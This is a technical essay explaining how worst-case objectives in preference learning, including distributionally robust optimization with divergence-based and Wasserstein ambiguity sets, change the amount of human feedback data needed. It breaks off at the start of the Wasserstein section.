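# The statistical price of pessimism: how worst-case objectives change the data needed to learn values from feedback

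## Sample size, error rates and the two meanings of pessimism

In machine learning, pessimism means choosing according to the worst case rather than an average or a best estimate. A pessimistic learner may optimize for the least favourable data it could meet after training, for the group of people it serves worst, or for the lowest value consistent with its evidence. Interest in these methods comes partly from safety, because a system trained on human judgments can fail in situations its training data hardly covered, and a worst-case criterion guards against some of those failures. The statistical price of pessimism is how much this caution changes the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

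Much of that data consists of human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two responses from a language model and ask which is better. They fit a scoring model to the answers, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this feedback as expensive, noisy and inconsistent between annotators. A method that needs sixteen times as many judgments for a modest gain in accuracy may therefore be too expensive to use.

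### One prompt, two responses

Take a single prompt with two candidate responses, A and B. A developer asks n people, drawn at random from everyone the system will serve, which one they prefer. Let p be the share of the whole population that prefers A, and p̂ the share in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the gap between them. With probability at least 1−δ,

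|p̂ − p| ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) treats a bound of this form as the foundation of ordinary supervised learning. With 1,000 people and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.043. If 600 of the 1,000 choose A, the developer can be 95% confident that p lies between 0.557 and 0.643. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 people halves the margin to 0.021.

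Solving the same formula for n shows that a margin of ε requires log(2/δ)/(2ε²) people. A margin of 0.05 takes 738 people and a margin of 0.025 takes 2,952. The *sample complexity* is the number of samples needed to reach accuracy ε with high probability. The *rate* is how error falls as n grows, here n^(-1/2). In general, an error of order n^(-a) means that accuracy ε needs about ε^(-1/a) samples. Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional samples than increasing accuracy. Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 0.05% multiplies the count by only about 2.2, because δ enters through a logarithm.

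To learn from comparisons across many prompts, one needs a model that links them. A *reward function* assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x, meant to measure how good the response is. The *Bradley–Terry model* connects rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, and a 75% preference to a difference of 1.10. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Liu and colleagues give the standard result that the error in the fitted weights then shrinks as n^(-1/2).

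Two estimates can converge at the same rate but need different amounts of data. For one pair, the error in the estimated reward difference is roughly 1/√(n·p(1−p)). With 1,000 comparisons, the error is about 0.065 when p is 0.6 and 0.32 when p is 0.99. Both errors fall as n^(-1/2), but the lopsided pair needs about 24 times as many comparisons for the same precision, because its estimate depends on the few responses that go against the majority.

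### Policies, values and coverage

A *policy* is a rule for acting. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each response given the prompt. In the two-response case, the policy is a single number, the probability of giving A. A policy's value is the average reward it earns. In tasks with several steps, the *value function* gives the expected sum of rewards from each starting situation (a "state") onward, usually with the reward at each later step multiplied by one more factor of γ, a discount factor below 1. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 at γ = 0.99, because it is proportional to the number of steps over which rewards still count for much.

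RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model as it was before preference training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 0.41. With β = 1 the best policy gives A 60% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this formula to write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, which lets developers fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

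*Offline data* are a fixed collection that the learner cannot add to. They usually come from another policy, which may have seldom done the things the learner wants to evaluate. *Coverage*, written C*, measures this mismatch as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the target policy goes there to how often the data do. The best possible value is 1. If the target policy always gives response A, and only one rated response in a hundred is an A, then C* is 100. Only n/C* of the n data points then bear on the response that matters, so the required sample size rises from order 1/ε² to order C*/ε². Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that nearly every sample-size bound in the field is a product of the same few factors: coverage, the complexity of the problem, a power of the horizon, 1/ε² and log(1/δ). Steier offers this as a way to read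 results, not as a theorem.

### Two ways to be pessimistic

In the earlier example with two responses, the system currently gives everyone B, and the developer is thinking of switching to A. A person counts as satisfied if the system gives them the response they prefer.

One cautious developer wants to serve the majority of the actual population and worries only about sampling error in the survey. This developer subtracts the Hoeffding margin from p̂ and switches to A only if the result is still above one half. If 60 people out of 100 prefer A, the lower bound is 0.60 − 0.136 = 0.464, and the system keeps giving B. If 600 out of 1,000 prefer A, the lower bound is 0.557, and it switches. This lower confidence bound is a *pessimistic estimate*, used here to pursue an ordinary average-case target. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, so with unlimited data this developer and an incautious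 one would do the same thing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) computes similar lower and upper bounds, both for rewards and for the chance that one response beats another, and uses them to guide the collection of preference data.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows what can happen without the deduction. It has two options, and it fits the present case if people score responses one at a time. A's true average score is 1, B's is 0, and each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data hold N−1 scores for A and one for B. Suppose the learner picks the response with the higher average. B's single score exceeds 1 at least 15% of the time, and A's average, though nearly exact, falls below 1 half the time. Both happen together with probability at least 0.075, and the learner then loses a full point. The expected loss therefore stays at 0.075 or more for every N, since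 all the extra data concern A. The deduction lowers each average by a margin that depends on how many scores it is based on. At 95% confidence, their formula takes about 3.2 points off B and almost nothing off A. B then wins only if its score is above about 4.2, which happens roughly once in 70,000 draws.

A different developer trusts the survey but worries that next year's users will differ from the people surveyed. This developer considers every population in which the share preferring A is within some ρ of p, and looks for the policy that satisfies the most people in the worst of them. Suppose p is 0.60 and ρ is 0.15, so the share may be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75. Always giving A satisfies 45% of people in the worst population, and always giving B satisfies 25%. Tossing a fair coin for each user satisfies 50% in every population, and no other policy guarantees as much. The developer would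 therefore choose the coin toss, and more comparisons would not change that choice even if they determined p exactly. In the surveyed population, the coin toss satisfies 50% of people, while always giving A would satisfy 60%. If ρ were 0.05 instead, the share would be at least 0.55 and the best policy would be to always give A.

This is a *worst-case objective*, a training target defined as the worst expected result over a fixed set. When the set consists of probability distributions around the data distribution, it is called an *ambiguity set* with radius ρ, and minimizing the largest expected loss over it is called *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO). The choice of set matters as much as its size. *TPO* (2026) applies the ambiguity to individual judgments by letting an imaginary adversary flip a recorded preference with probability up to ρ. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement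 Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to the prompts and takes the worst loss over all prompt distributions within total-variation distance ρ. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.) *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, in general, ambiguity sets based on KL divergence reweight the recorded examples, while those based on Wasserstein distance allow the examples themselves to move. It also lists lower average utility among the drawbacks, which corresponds to the ten points lost to the coin toss.

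The two kinds of pessimism are easy to confuse because both take a minimum over a set. A lower confidence bound is the worst value of p compatible with the survey, but the set of compatible values shrinks to a point as n grows, while an ambiguity set keeps its radius. If some caution would remain even with infinite data, the paper is using an ambiguity set.

The two meanings of pessimism also raise different questions about how much data is needed. A learner that uses pessimistic estimates has the same target as one that doesn't, so we can compare how much data each needs to reach it. A worst-case objective changes the target. Liu and colleagues ask whether preference learning should aim at average utility, the utility of a subgroup or some robust aggregate, and no number of comparisons can settle that. Once someone has chosen the target, statistics can determine how many comparisons it requires.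 In the example, the worst-case share is p − ρ, and subtracting a known constant adds no error, so the new target requires no more comparisons than the old one. A worst case requires extra data only when it depends on something harder to estimate than a plain average, such as a rare kind of prompt.

### Rates and bounds

The table shows how much data it takes to improve accuracy at the rates that come up most often.

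| Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2 times | 10 times |
| n^(-1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| n^(-1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| n^(-1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| n^(-1/5) | 32 times | 100,000 times |

A team with 1,000 comparisons that wants to halve its error must therefore reach 4,000 at the rate n^(-1/2), but 16,000 at n^(-1/4).

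The table leaves out the constant in front of the rate, which can matter more than the exponent. An error of 10·n^(-1/2) is larger than an error of n^(-1/4) until n passes 10,000. Jiang and Xie give a more extreme example, a method that evaluates a new policy on another policy's data by weighting each whole sequence of actions according to how much likelier the new policy makes it. The error falls as n^(-1/2), but if the new policy can be twice as likely to take each action, the sample size in the bound includes a factor of 2 for every step, or about a million over 20 steps.

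An *upper bound* is a guarantee that a particular method needs at most a certain number of samples. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for counting votes. A *lower bound* is a proof that every possible method needs at least a certain number of samples on some problem in a stated class. For the survey, suppose p is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each comparison carries information of order ε² about which value is correct, and the information from independent comparisons adds up, so no method can reliably distinguish the two values until n is of order 1/ε². Counting votes needs no more than that, apart from constants. A method is *minimax optimal* if its upper bound matches the lower bound for the class, usually up to constants and logarithms.

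"Minimax" refers to a different worst case, in which theorists grade a method by how it does on the hardest problem in the class. This is unrelated to how cautious the learner is. Counting votes, for example, is minimax optimal even though it is not a pessimistic method.

### Two papers, two kinds of error

Published rates often describe different quantities. *Parameter error* is the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones. *Excess loss* is how much worse the learned solution's objective is than the best. If the true share of people who prefer A is 0.60 and the estimate is 0.57, the parameter error is 0.03, but the excess loss is zero because a developer who follows the majority picks A either way. If the true share is 0.501, a tiny parameter error can change the choice, but this lowers satisfaction by only 0.2 percentage points.

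The relationship between parameter error and excess loss depends on the shape of the objective. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped objective, excess loss grows with the square of the parameter error, so a parameter error of n^(-1/2) means an excess loss of 1/n, and a parameter error of n^(-1/4) means an excess loss of n^(-1/2). On a nearly flat objective, the parameters can be far off with almost no excess loss. At a sharp kink, excess loss shrinks in proportion to parameter error. Comparing one paper's parameter error with another's excess loss therefore doesn't show which method needs more data unless we know the shape of the objective.

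*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a bound of order n^(-1/2) on the *squared* distance between learned and best parameters, so the bound on the distance itself is of order n^(-1/4). Halving that second bound takes sixteen times the data, not the four times that a reader who missed the square would expect.

The confusion recurs in a later paper, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which reports a "fast" rate of d/n, where d is the number of parameters, and contrasts it with earlier "parameter rates" of √(d/n). Its proof starts from an excess loss of order d/n, up to a logarithm, and uses the bowl shape of the objective to bound the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters. The earlier theorem also concerned a squared distance. As plain distances, the newer rate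 is n^(-1/2) and the earlier one is n^(-1/4). The gap between the two rates doesn't by itself show whether the slower one reflects the method or only its proof.

The sample size n can mean different things. Chen and colleagues report some results in samples per state-action pair and others in total samples. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the total is 10,000 times the per-pair count.

### Why a rate can be slow

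Suppose a paper proves that the error of some cautious method falls at least as fast as n^(-1/4). By itself, the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the true error may fall much faster. A disappointing bound has four possible explanations, each calling for a different response and different evidence.

The objective may be hard for every method, but only a lower bound over all methods can establish this. That bound must use the same measure of error, class of problems and kind of data as the upper bound. For example, a lower bound on parameter error doesn't rule out a faster rate for excess loss. If a matching lower bound exists, no algorithm can improve the rate, so the remaining options are to collect the data required or to change the objective or the assumptions.

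The algorithm may also be poor. Showing this requires a problem on which it actually performs badly and another algorithm with a better guarantee. The clearest case is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. It is not a pessimistic method, but its sample requirements are unusually well understood. Chen and colleagues prove that Q-learning reaches accuracy ε with a number of samples that grows as the fourth power of the effective horizon. They also give a problem with four states and two actions on which it cannot do better than the fourth power, at least with the usual step sizes. A method that first estimates how the environment behaves and then plans in the estimated environment needs only the third power, which matches the lower bound for all methods. At an effective horizon of 100, Q-learning therefore needs about 100 times as many samples.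 The common explanation is that it repeatedly takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to select an estimate that is too high.

Sometimes a sample-size bound is large only because the proof is loose. A sharper proof for the same algorithm would show this, but until someone finds one, we can't tell whether the proof is loose or the algorithm is poor. For Q-learning, Chen and colleagues first give a short argument that yields the fifth power of the horizon, then a more careful one that yields the fourth. The algorithm is the same in both, so the extra factor came from the first proof.

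Successive proofs have also reduced the amount of data that the estimate-then-plan method was thought to need. In 2013 Azar and colleagues proved the method optimal, but only once the total sample size passed a threshold proportional to the square of the number of states. In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues reduced the threshold to one proportional to the number of states. From 2020 Li and colleagues removed it for a version that adds small random changes to the rewards, and in 2025 Zurek and Chen showed that the random changes were unnecessary. The original method had therefore never needed the large initial dataset that the earlier proofs required. The known lower bounds had never ruled out success below the threshold, so the question had remained open until then.

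The last possibility is that the assumptions allow problems that may not occur in practice. A lower bound needs only one hard problem in the class, and that problem may be contrived. In the example of the two responses, suppose the developer picks whichever response wins the survey. If p can be anything, the worst excess loss falls as n^(-1/2). The worst case has p within about 1/√n of one half, so it moves closer to a tie as the survey grows. But if one response always has at least 60% support, the chance of picking the wrong one is at most exp(−0.02n), which is 5% for 150 people and about two in a billion for 1,000. Restricting the class of problems, with the same survey and method, therefore replaces a slow power of n with exponential decay.

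Establishing this explanation requires a condition that excludes the hard problems, a proof of the faster rate under that condition, and measurements showing that real problems satisfy it. Theory papers usually supply the condition and the proof, but the measurements have to come from actual preference data, for example by counting how many pairs of responses split people nearly evenly. Simulations are weaker evidence, because if the error falls faster than the theorem guarantees, the proof may be loose or the test problems may be easy, and the experiment alone cannot show which.

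## Worst case over reweighted data

In the two-response example, the worst-case share was the surveyed share minus a constant, so estimating it took no more comparisons than estimating the average. The worst case can take more data to estimate with the ambiguity sets that DRO researchers use most often, because these sets let an imaginary adversary make some outcomes more common and others less common. A strong enough adversary can turn an outcome too rare to appear in the data into a sizeable part of the worst case.

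Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from a language model's traffic and has people check the responses. The loss is 1 if a response is harmful and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the share of harmful responses in current traffic. The worst-case loss is the highest share under any traffic that could replace it.

### The adversary's budget

Let P be the distribution that produces the data and Q the one that replaces it. The weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times likelier outcome x is under Q. An *f-divergence* measures the distance from P to Q by averaging a convex function f of these weights, with f(1) = 0:

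D(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(w(X)) ].

The learner picks the parameters θ that minimize

R(θ) = max { E_Q[ loss(θ; X) ] : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

In practice the learner doesn't know P and uses the sample in its place. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the adversary as reweighting the data points within a budget. It can make a kind of prompt a thousand times more common, but it can't introduce one with probability zero. The paper also distinguishes DRO, which guards against a change that comes after the learner has decided, from classical robust statistics, which tries to undo contamination that happened before the learner saw the data.

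The Cressie–Read family covers many of the usual choices of f with a single exponent k > 1:

f(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k−1)).

Setting k = 2 gives the chi-squared divergence, (t−1)²/2, and letting k fall to 1 gives the KL divergence. Because the weights average to 1 under P, the constraint simplifies to E_P[w^k] ≤ 1 + k(k−1)ρ, which caps the k-th moment of the weights. A very large weight counts much more toward this cap when k is large than when k is close to 1.

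The worst case over all these distributions reduces to a minimization over one number, η. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

R(θ) = min over η of { c · ( E_P[ (loss − η)₊^(k*) ] )^(1/k*) + η },

where c = (1 + k(k−1)ρ)^(1/k), k* = k/(k−1), and (z)₊ is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One direction follows from Hölder's inequality. For any η, the expected loss under Q is at most η plus the average of w·(loss − η)₊. Hölder's inequality bounds that average by the k-th moment of the weights, which the budget caps at c, times the k*-th moment of the excess losses, with the matching roots taken. The best η makes the bound exact.

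The learner thus minimizes a moment of the losses above a threshold. This is the second moment for k = 2, the third for k = 1.5 and the fifth for k = 1.25. High moments depend on a few extreme values, which are the values a sample is most likely to miss.

In an experiment by Duchi and Namkoong, reweighting helped most when the training data contained enough examples of the rare group to reweight. They trained digit classifiers on handwritten images, with typewritten ones replacing a small part of the data, and used the chi-squared set with ρ = 50. When a tenth of the training images were typewritten, about 600 per digit, ordinary training misclassified 2.1% of typewritten test images and robust training misclassified 0.61%. With six typewritten images per digit, the errors were 12.1% and 10.4%, and with none they were 17.4% and 16.8%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 points.

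### Raising the weight of a rare event

How far can the adversary raise an event of probability p? Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give the exact answer. The adversary does best with one weight on the event and another on everything else, so the highest probability q it can reach solves

q^k / p^(k−1) + (1−q)^k / (1−p)^(k−1) = 1 + k(k−1)ρ,

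unless p is already large enough for q to reach 1. When p is tiny, q is small too and the second term is close to 1. What remains is q^k / p^(k−1) ≈ k(k−1)ρ, which gives

q ≈ (k(k−1)ρ)^(1/k) · p^(1/k*).

With k = 1.25, ρ = 1 and p = 1/100,000, the approximation gives 3.9%, and solving the full equation gives 4.5%, so the adversary has made the event about 4,500 times more common. The chi-squared case has an exact formula, q = p + √(2ρp(1−p)), which gives 0.45% for the same event.

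| Probability in the data | Highest probability, k = 2, ρ = 1 | Highest probability, k = 1.25, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 52% | 65% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.6% | 14% |
| 1/100,000 | 0.45% | 4.5% |

Both adversaries can make an event certain once its probability in the data reaches about one third. They differ most on rare events, where the adversary with k = 1.25 is ten times as strong by the last row. The two sets could therefore seem nearly equivalent to someone who compared them only on common kinds of prompt.

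### A lower bound for every method

A sample of 100,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of an event with probability 1/100,000. This is enough to prove that every method has a slow rate when k is small. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) and Duchi and Namkoong both use a pair of distributions like the following.

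In one possible world, the model never responds harmfully. Its worst-case loss is zero, because reweighting can't raise a probability of zero. In another, one prompt in n is of a kind that always draws a harmful response, and the worst-case loss is about C·n^(-1/k*), where C = (k(k−1)ρ)^(1/k).

In the world with harmful responses, n random prompts include none of the harmful kind with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.37. The data then look exactly as they would if the model were harmless, so a method has to report the same estimate in both worlds. Suppose the estimate is below half of C·n^(-1/k*). Then the method is wrong by at least half of C·n^(-1/k*) whenever the harmful kind exists but the sample misses it. If the estimate is higher than that, the method is wrong by at least as much every time the model is harmless. No method can therefore guarantee a smaller error with more than about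 63% confidence. (Letting the method randomize changes only the constants.)

At k = 1.25, ρ = 1 and n = 100,000, the unavoidable error is about 2.25 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality puts the ordinary average within 0.43 points at 95% confidence from the same data.

The argument also applies to learning. Suppose the developer can choose between the current model and a filtered version whose responses are slightly less useful, with a loss of 0.0225 on every prompt. If the model is harmless, filtering raises the worst-case loss by 0.0225. If the harmful kind exists, the current model has a worst-case loss of 0.045, which is 0.0225 more than the filtered version's. A sample with no harmful responses doesn't show which choice is right, so any rule for choosing has an excess worst-case loss of 0.0225 in one of the two cases. Duchi and Namkoong prove a bound with the same power of n for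 a simple linear loss.

Ordinary sampling noise adds its own limit of order n^(-1/2), whatever k is. The slower of the two rates wins, so the excess worst-case loss is of order

n^(-1/(k* ∨ 2)),

where k* ∨ 2 is the larger of k* and 2. Duchi and Namkoong show that minimizing the worst-case loss on the sample achieves this rate, up to logarithms, when losses are bounded. Their upper and lower bounds agree in n, though not in how they depend on the number of parameters.

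At k = 2, reweighting can raise the probability of an event from 1/n to about √(2ρ/n). This is the same order as sampling noise, so the chi-squared set keeps the usual n^(-1/2) error rate. For smaller k, the error from rare events exceeds sampling noise. Halving the error then takes 8 times the data at k = 1.5, 32 times at k = 1.25, and 2,048 times at k = 1.1, where k* is 11.

Changing the objective can remove the need for this extra data, but improving the algorithm can't. The choice of k is often hard to justify anyway. Duchi and Namkoong call the lack of guidance on choosing the set the most important limitation of their work. They suggest splitting the training data into deliberately dissimilar groups and picking the k and ρ that do best on the worst held-out group, but they offer this only as a heuristic.

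Different data could also help. The bound assumes that prompts are sampled at random from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't apply to a developer who also searches for prompts that elicit harmful responses.

### Slow in the worst case, fast on a fixed problem

Duchi and Namkoong also prove that, under smoothness conditions and if the best parameters are unique, the error in the learned parameters multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution. The parameter error then falls as n^(-1/2), even for k close to 1. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, this corresponds to an excess worst-case loss of order 1/n, which falls much faster than n^(-1/5) and so seems to contradict their lower bound.

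The two results treat P differently as n grows. The normal approximation holds it fixed. If the harmful kind of prompt has probability 1/100,000, a sample of ten million prompts contains about 100 of that kind, so the developer can estimate that probability to within about 10%. With k = 1.25, the worst-case loss is 4.5%. Because q grows only slowly with p, the estimate of that loss has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which halves when the amount of data quadruples.

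The lower bound lets the hard problem change with n. For ten million prompts, the hard problem includes a harmful kind of prompt with probability one in ten million, which the sample would miss 37% of the time. Each such problem eventually reaches the faster rate, but no single sample size is enough for every problem in the class. The near-tied survey in the previous section worked the same way, with p moving closer to one half as the survey grew.

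The relevant result depends on what the developer can rule out. If every kind of prompt that could cause serious harm makes up at least one in 1,000 of traffic, a sample of 100,000 contains at least about 100 examples of each, and the n^(-1/2) behaviour is a reasonable guide. The developer would need a reason from outside the sample to believe this, because the sample provides almost no information about kinds of prompt much rarer than 1/n.

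### Other divergences

Li explains why the choice of divergence matters so much. To raise an event's probability from p to q, the adversary gives it weight w = q/p. This adds p·f(w) to the divergence, which equals q·f(w)/w. The ratio f(w)/w is therefore the divergence added per unit of probability moved onto the event. As the event gets rarer, w grows, and the choice of divergence determines whether f(w)/w grows too.

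For chi-squared, the divergence incurred per unit of added probability grows in proportion to w. For total variation it stays bounded, so the adversary can add ρ to the probability of any event with nonzero probability, however rare. The two-world argument then shows that no number of samples is enough for all distributions. For any sample size, the harmful kind of prompt can be so rare that the sample almost certainly misses it, yet its worst-case probability is still at least ρ. Li shows that the same holds for the Hellinger distance. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses total variation for prompts.

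Li also shows that the extra data requirement disappears if the adversary can put weight on outcomes that the data distribution never produces. With total variation, the worst-case share of harmful responses is then p + ρ, even when p is zero, so the adversary again adds a known constant, as in the survey example. But the objective then penalizes the developer for harmful responses that the model may be incapable of producing.

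The KL divergence lies between these cases, because the divergence needed to raise an event's probability by a factor of w grows only as the logarithm of w. With ρ = 1, a KL adversary can raise an event of probability 1.8 in a million to 10%, or one of probability 4 in 100 billion to 5%. By the two-world argument, guaranteeing an error below 5 points takes more than half a million samples, and below 2.5 points about 26 billion. The requirement grows exponentially in 1/ε, faster than any of the rates in the previous section's table. This bound is for a KL set of fixed radius around the data distribution, so it doesn't apply to the KL penalty in RLHF, which restricts the policy and doesn't let an adversary reweight the data.

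### Classifiers and a gap that proofs closed

For classifiers with a loss of 0 or 1, results became much more precise in 2026. The usual measure of the size of a class of classifiers is its VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning takes about d/ε² samples in general, and d/ε if some classifier in the class makes no errors.

According to Aigner-Horev and colleagues, Zhou and Liu proved in 2023 that learning under the chi-squared worst case needs at most about d/ε⁴ samples in general and d/ε² if an error-free classifier exists. The corresponding lower bounds were d/ε² and d/ε, and it was unclear in both cases whether the extra powers of 1/ε in the upper bounds were necessary.

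Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that about d/ε² samples are enough in general, so the fourth power was an artifact of the earlier proof. In the error-free case, they raise the lower bound to d/ε², so the extra samples are necessary. For other values of k, with ρ fixed, the sample requirements are d/ε^(k* ∨ 2) in general and d/ε^(k*) in the error-free case, up to logarithms.

The error-free case follows from the square root in the chi-squared formula. With ρ = 1, a worst-case error of 10% requires an ordinary error of about 0.46%, while a worst-case error of 1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.005%. Making the worst-case target ten times stricter therefore requires an ordinary error about 90 times smaller. When an error-free classifier exists, ordinary error falls as 1/n, so the stricter target takes roughly 90 times as much data, compared with 10 times for an equally tightened target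 on ordinary error. The extra data needed also depends on the radius ρ. For chi-squared, the required sample size is the larger of d/ε and ρd/ε², apart from constants, so robustness adds little to the requirement until ρ exceeds ε.

For this loss, the learning algorithm doesn't have to change. The worst-case error never falls when the ordinary error rises, so a classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample also has the lowest worst-case error there. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that ordinary training achieves the robust rates up to logarithmic factors. The extra data is needed because the standard of success is stricter. This equivalence is specific to losses with two values. In the digit experiment, where the training loss varied continuously, robust training produced different classifiers from ordinary training.

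### The worst fraction of outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average loss in the worst α fraction of outcomes. It is also the highest average loss under any distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. Duchi and Namkoong note that minimizing CVaR therefore amounts to protecting every subpopulation that makes up at least α of the whole, even if no one has specified in advance who belongs to it.

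The cap on weights limits how much the adversary can inflate rare events. An event of probability p can rise to at most p/α, so one that appears once in n draws has weight at most 1/(αn) in the worst case. The estimate still has ordinary sampling noise, but its effective sample size is about αn instead of n. With 10,000 responses and α = 0.01, the estimate is the average of the 100 highest losses.

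Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the CVaR of a sample of size n is, on average, below the true value, by at most order (αn)^(-1/2). The sample estimate is therefore biased toward optimism, even though it estimates a worst case.

The factor of 1/α is unavoidable. Suppose the share of harmful responses is either α/2 or α/2 + αε, so that the CVaR is either 1/2 or 1/2 + ε. Each observation has a variance of about α/2, so telling apart the two shares, which differ by αε, takes on the order of α/(αε)² = 1/(αε²) samples. The margin of 0.05 that took 738 people in the survey would take on the order of 70,000 at α = 0.01. This multiple is large, but it stays fixed as accuracy improves. Halving the error still takes four times the data, compared with 32 times for the Cressie–Read set with k = 1.25.

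Levy and colleagues reduced a similar factor in the computation needed for training. They count gradient evaluations, each of which computes how the loss on one example changes with the parameters. For convex losses, an earlier method had a guarantee of order 1/(α²ε²) evaluations. Their method needs about 1/(αε²), and they prove a matching lower bound. At α = 0.01, the guaranteed number of evaluations falls by a factor of about 100. The earlier figure was only an upper bound, so the actual saving could be smaller.

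### When the radius shrinks

So far ρ has stayed fixed as n grows, which is what makes the target a worst-case objective. The same formula does something else if the radius shrinks. For the chi-squared set, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the adversary can add at most √(2ρ) standard deviations to the average loss, and it can add exactly that much when the radius is small enough to keep every weight positive. If the radius around the sample is ρ/n, the worst case becomes

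average loss + √( 2ρ · variance / n ).

The added term is √(2ρ) times the standard error of the average loss. Adding it to the average gives an upper confidence bound on the ordinary expected loss, so the method now estimates an average-case target pessimistically. It penalizes options whose losses vary a lot, because their expected losses are harder to estimate from the sample.

Such a penalty can speed up learning. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.5 on every response, while another has a loss of 1 on 52% of responses and 0 on the rest. With 1,000 responses from each, a learner that compares average losses picks the worse model in about 10% of samples. Adding the penalty with ρ = 2, which equals two standard errors, reduces this to fewer than one sample in 1,000.

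The advantage grows with n if ρ increases like log n. A learner that compares averages can still choose the variable model when it is worse by about n^(-1/2), which gives an excess loss of that order. The penalized learner makes this mistake with probability of order 1/n or less. Its main remaining risk is a loss too rare to appear in the sample, but an event of probability 1/n adds only about 1/n to an ordinary average. When the best option has almost no variance, the penalty therefore reduces the excess loss from order n^(-1/2) to about 1/n, apart from logarithms. In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) credit Duchi and Namkoong's work on variance regularization with establishing this benefit for losses that vary little.

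The penalty hurts when the model with the variable loss is the better one. If the second model has a loss of 1 on only 48% of responses, comparing averages selects it about 90% of the time. The penalized learner selects the constant model in about three quarters of samples, and each time its average loss is 0.02 higher than the second model's.

The effect of pessimism depends on how fast the radius shrinks. In *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet and Shapiro (2023) distinguish three cases by comparing the term the adversary adds with the sampling error. For the chi-squared set, that term is proportional to the square root of the radius. A radius that shrinks faster than 1/n has a negligible effect, and one of order 1/n acts as the variance penalty. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the added term outweighs the sampling error. Blanchet and Shapiro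 point out that the common recommendation to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability usually leads to this last case. They advise using such a large radius only when there is reason to expect conditions in use to differ substantially from those that produced the data.

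## Worst case over shifted data points

An adversary who only reweights data can't produce an outcome that never occurs under the data distribution, but real changes often produce such outcomes. For example, users may phrase an old request in words that no one used in the training data, or a camera may go slightly out of focus. *Wasserstein* ambiguity sets cover these changes because they let the adversary move the data points themselves. The first general guarantees for these sets seemed to require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each data point. Later proofs showed that most uses of the method don't need that much data.

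### Distance as transport

Suppose each prompt has a numerical feature, and the data consist of four prompts with values 1, 2, 3 and 6. Next year's prompts might have values 1, 2, 3 and 10. No reweighting of the original four puts any probability at 10, so the KL and chi-squared divergences of the new distribution from the old one are infinite. The change is small, however, when measured by how far the probability moves. A quarter of it moves 4 units, so the average distance is 1.

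The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. Blanchet and colleagues compare it to the cheapest way of shovelling a pile of sand into a hole. In symbols,

W_p(P, Q)^p = min over pairings π of E_π[ ‖X − X′‖^p ],

where a pairing π specifies how much probability goes from each place to each other place. Shifting all four prompts by 1 also gives W_1 = 1. With p = 2, that shift still has a distance of 1, but moving one prompt by 4 has a distance of 2, because squaring makes long moves more expensive.

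The worst case over every distribution within ρ of P has a simpler dual form, which Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, writes as

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + E_P[ max over x′ of ( loss(x′) − λ‖x′ − X‖^p ) ] }.

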